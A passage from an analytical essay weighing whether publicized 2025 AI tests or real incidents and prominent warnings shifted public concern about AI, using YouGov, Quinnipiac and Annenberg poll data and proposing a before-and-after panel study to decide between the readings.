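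The evidence only partly supports the opposite reading, that tests change little and only real incidents or warnings from prominent people move opinion. Searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025 after news coverage of a teenager's suicide, which fits this reading, as do YouGov's reports of rising worry. The flat Quinnipiac figure does not fit well, since by then there had been both an incident and a warning. The 2023 extinction statement does not fit well either, since its signatories were about as prominent as the AI industry could supply. And if the rise in YouGov's 2025 polls was real, concern about extinction grew when there had been tests but no comparable incident, so incidents and warnings are not the only things that move opinion.

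The published data are compatible with weak versions of both readings. The reports could have made a minority more receptive, and the events of 2026 could then have moved those people further. To choose between the readings, researchers would need answers from the same people before and after the break-in, and would need to know which of them had heard about the 2025 tests. If hearing about the tests made people more receptive, their worry should have risen more in 2026 than that of similar people who had not heard, unless their earlier answers were already too near the top of the scale to show the increase.

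Annenberg could run part of this test by interviewing its panel again. Judging by the panel's past precision, a new round would reliably detect a change of about five percentage points in the share of people who expect AI to harm the country. Annenberg would have to add a question about whether people had heard of the 2025 tests, and they would be recalling news more than a year old. The panel also has no baseline for fears about human survival or loss of control, because Annenberg didn't ask about them in either of its two 2026 rounds.
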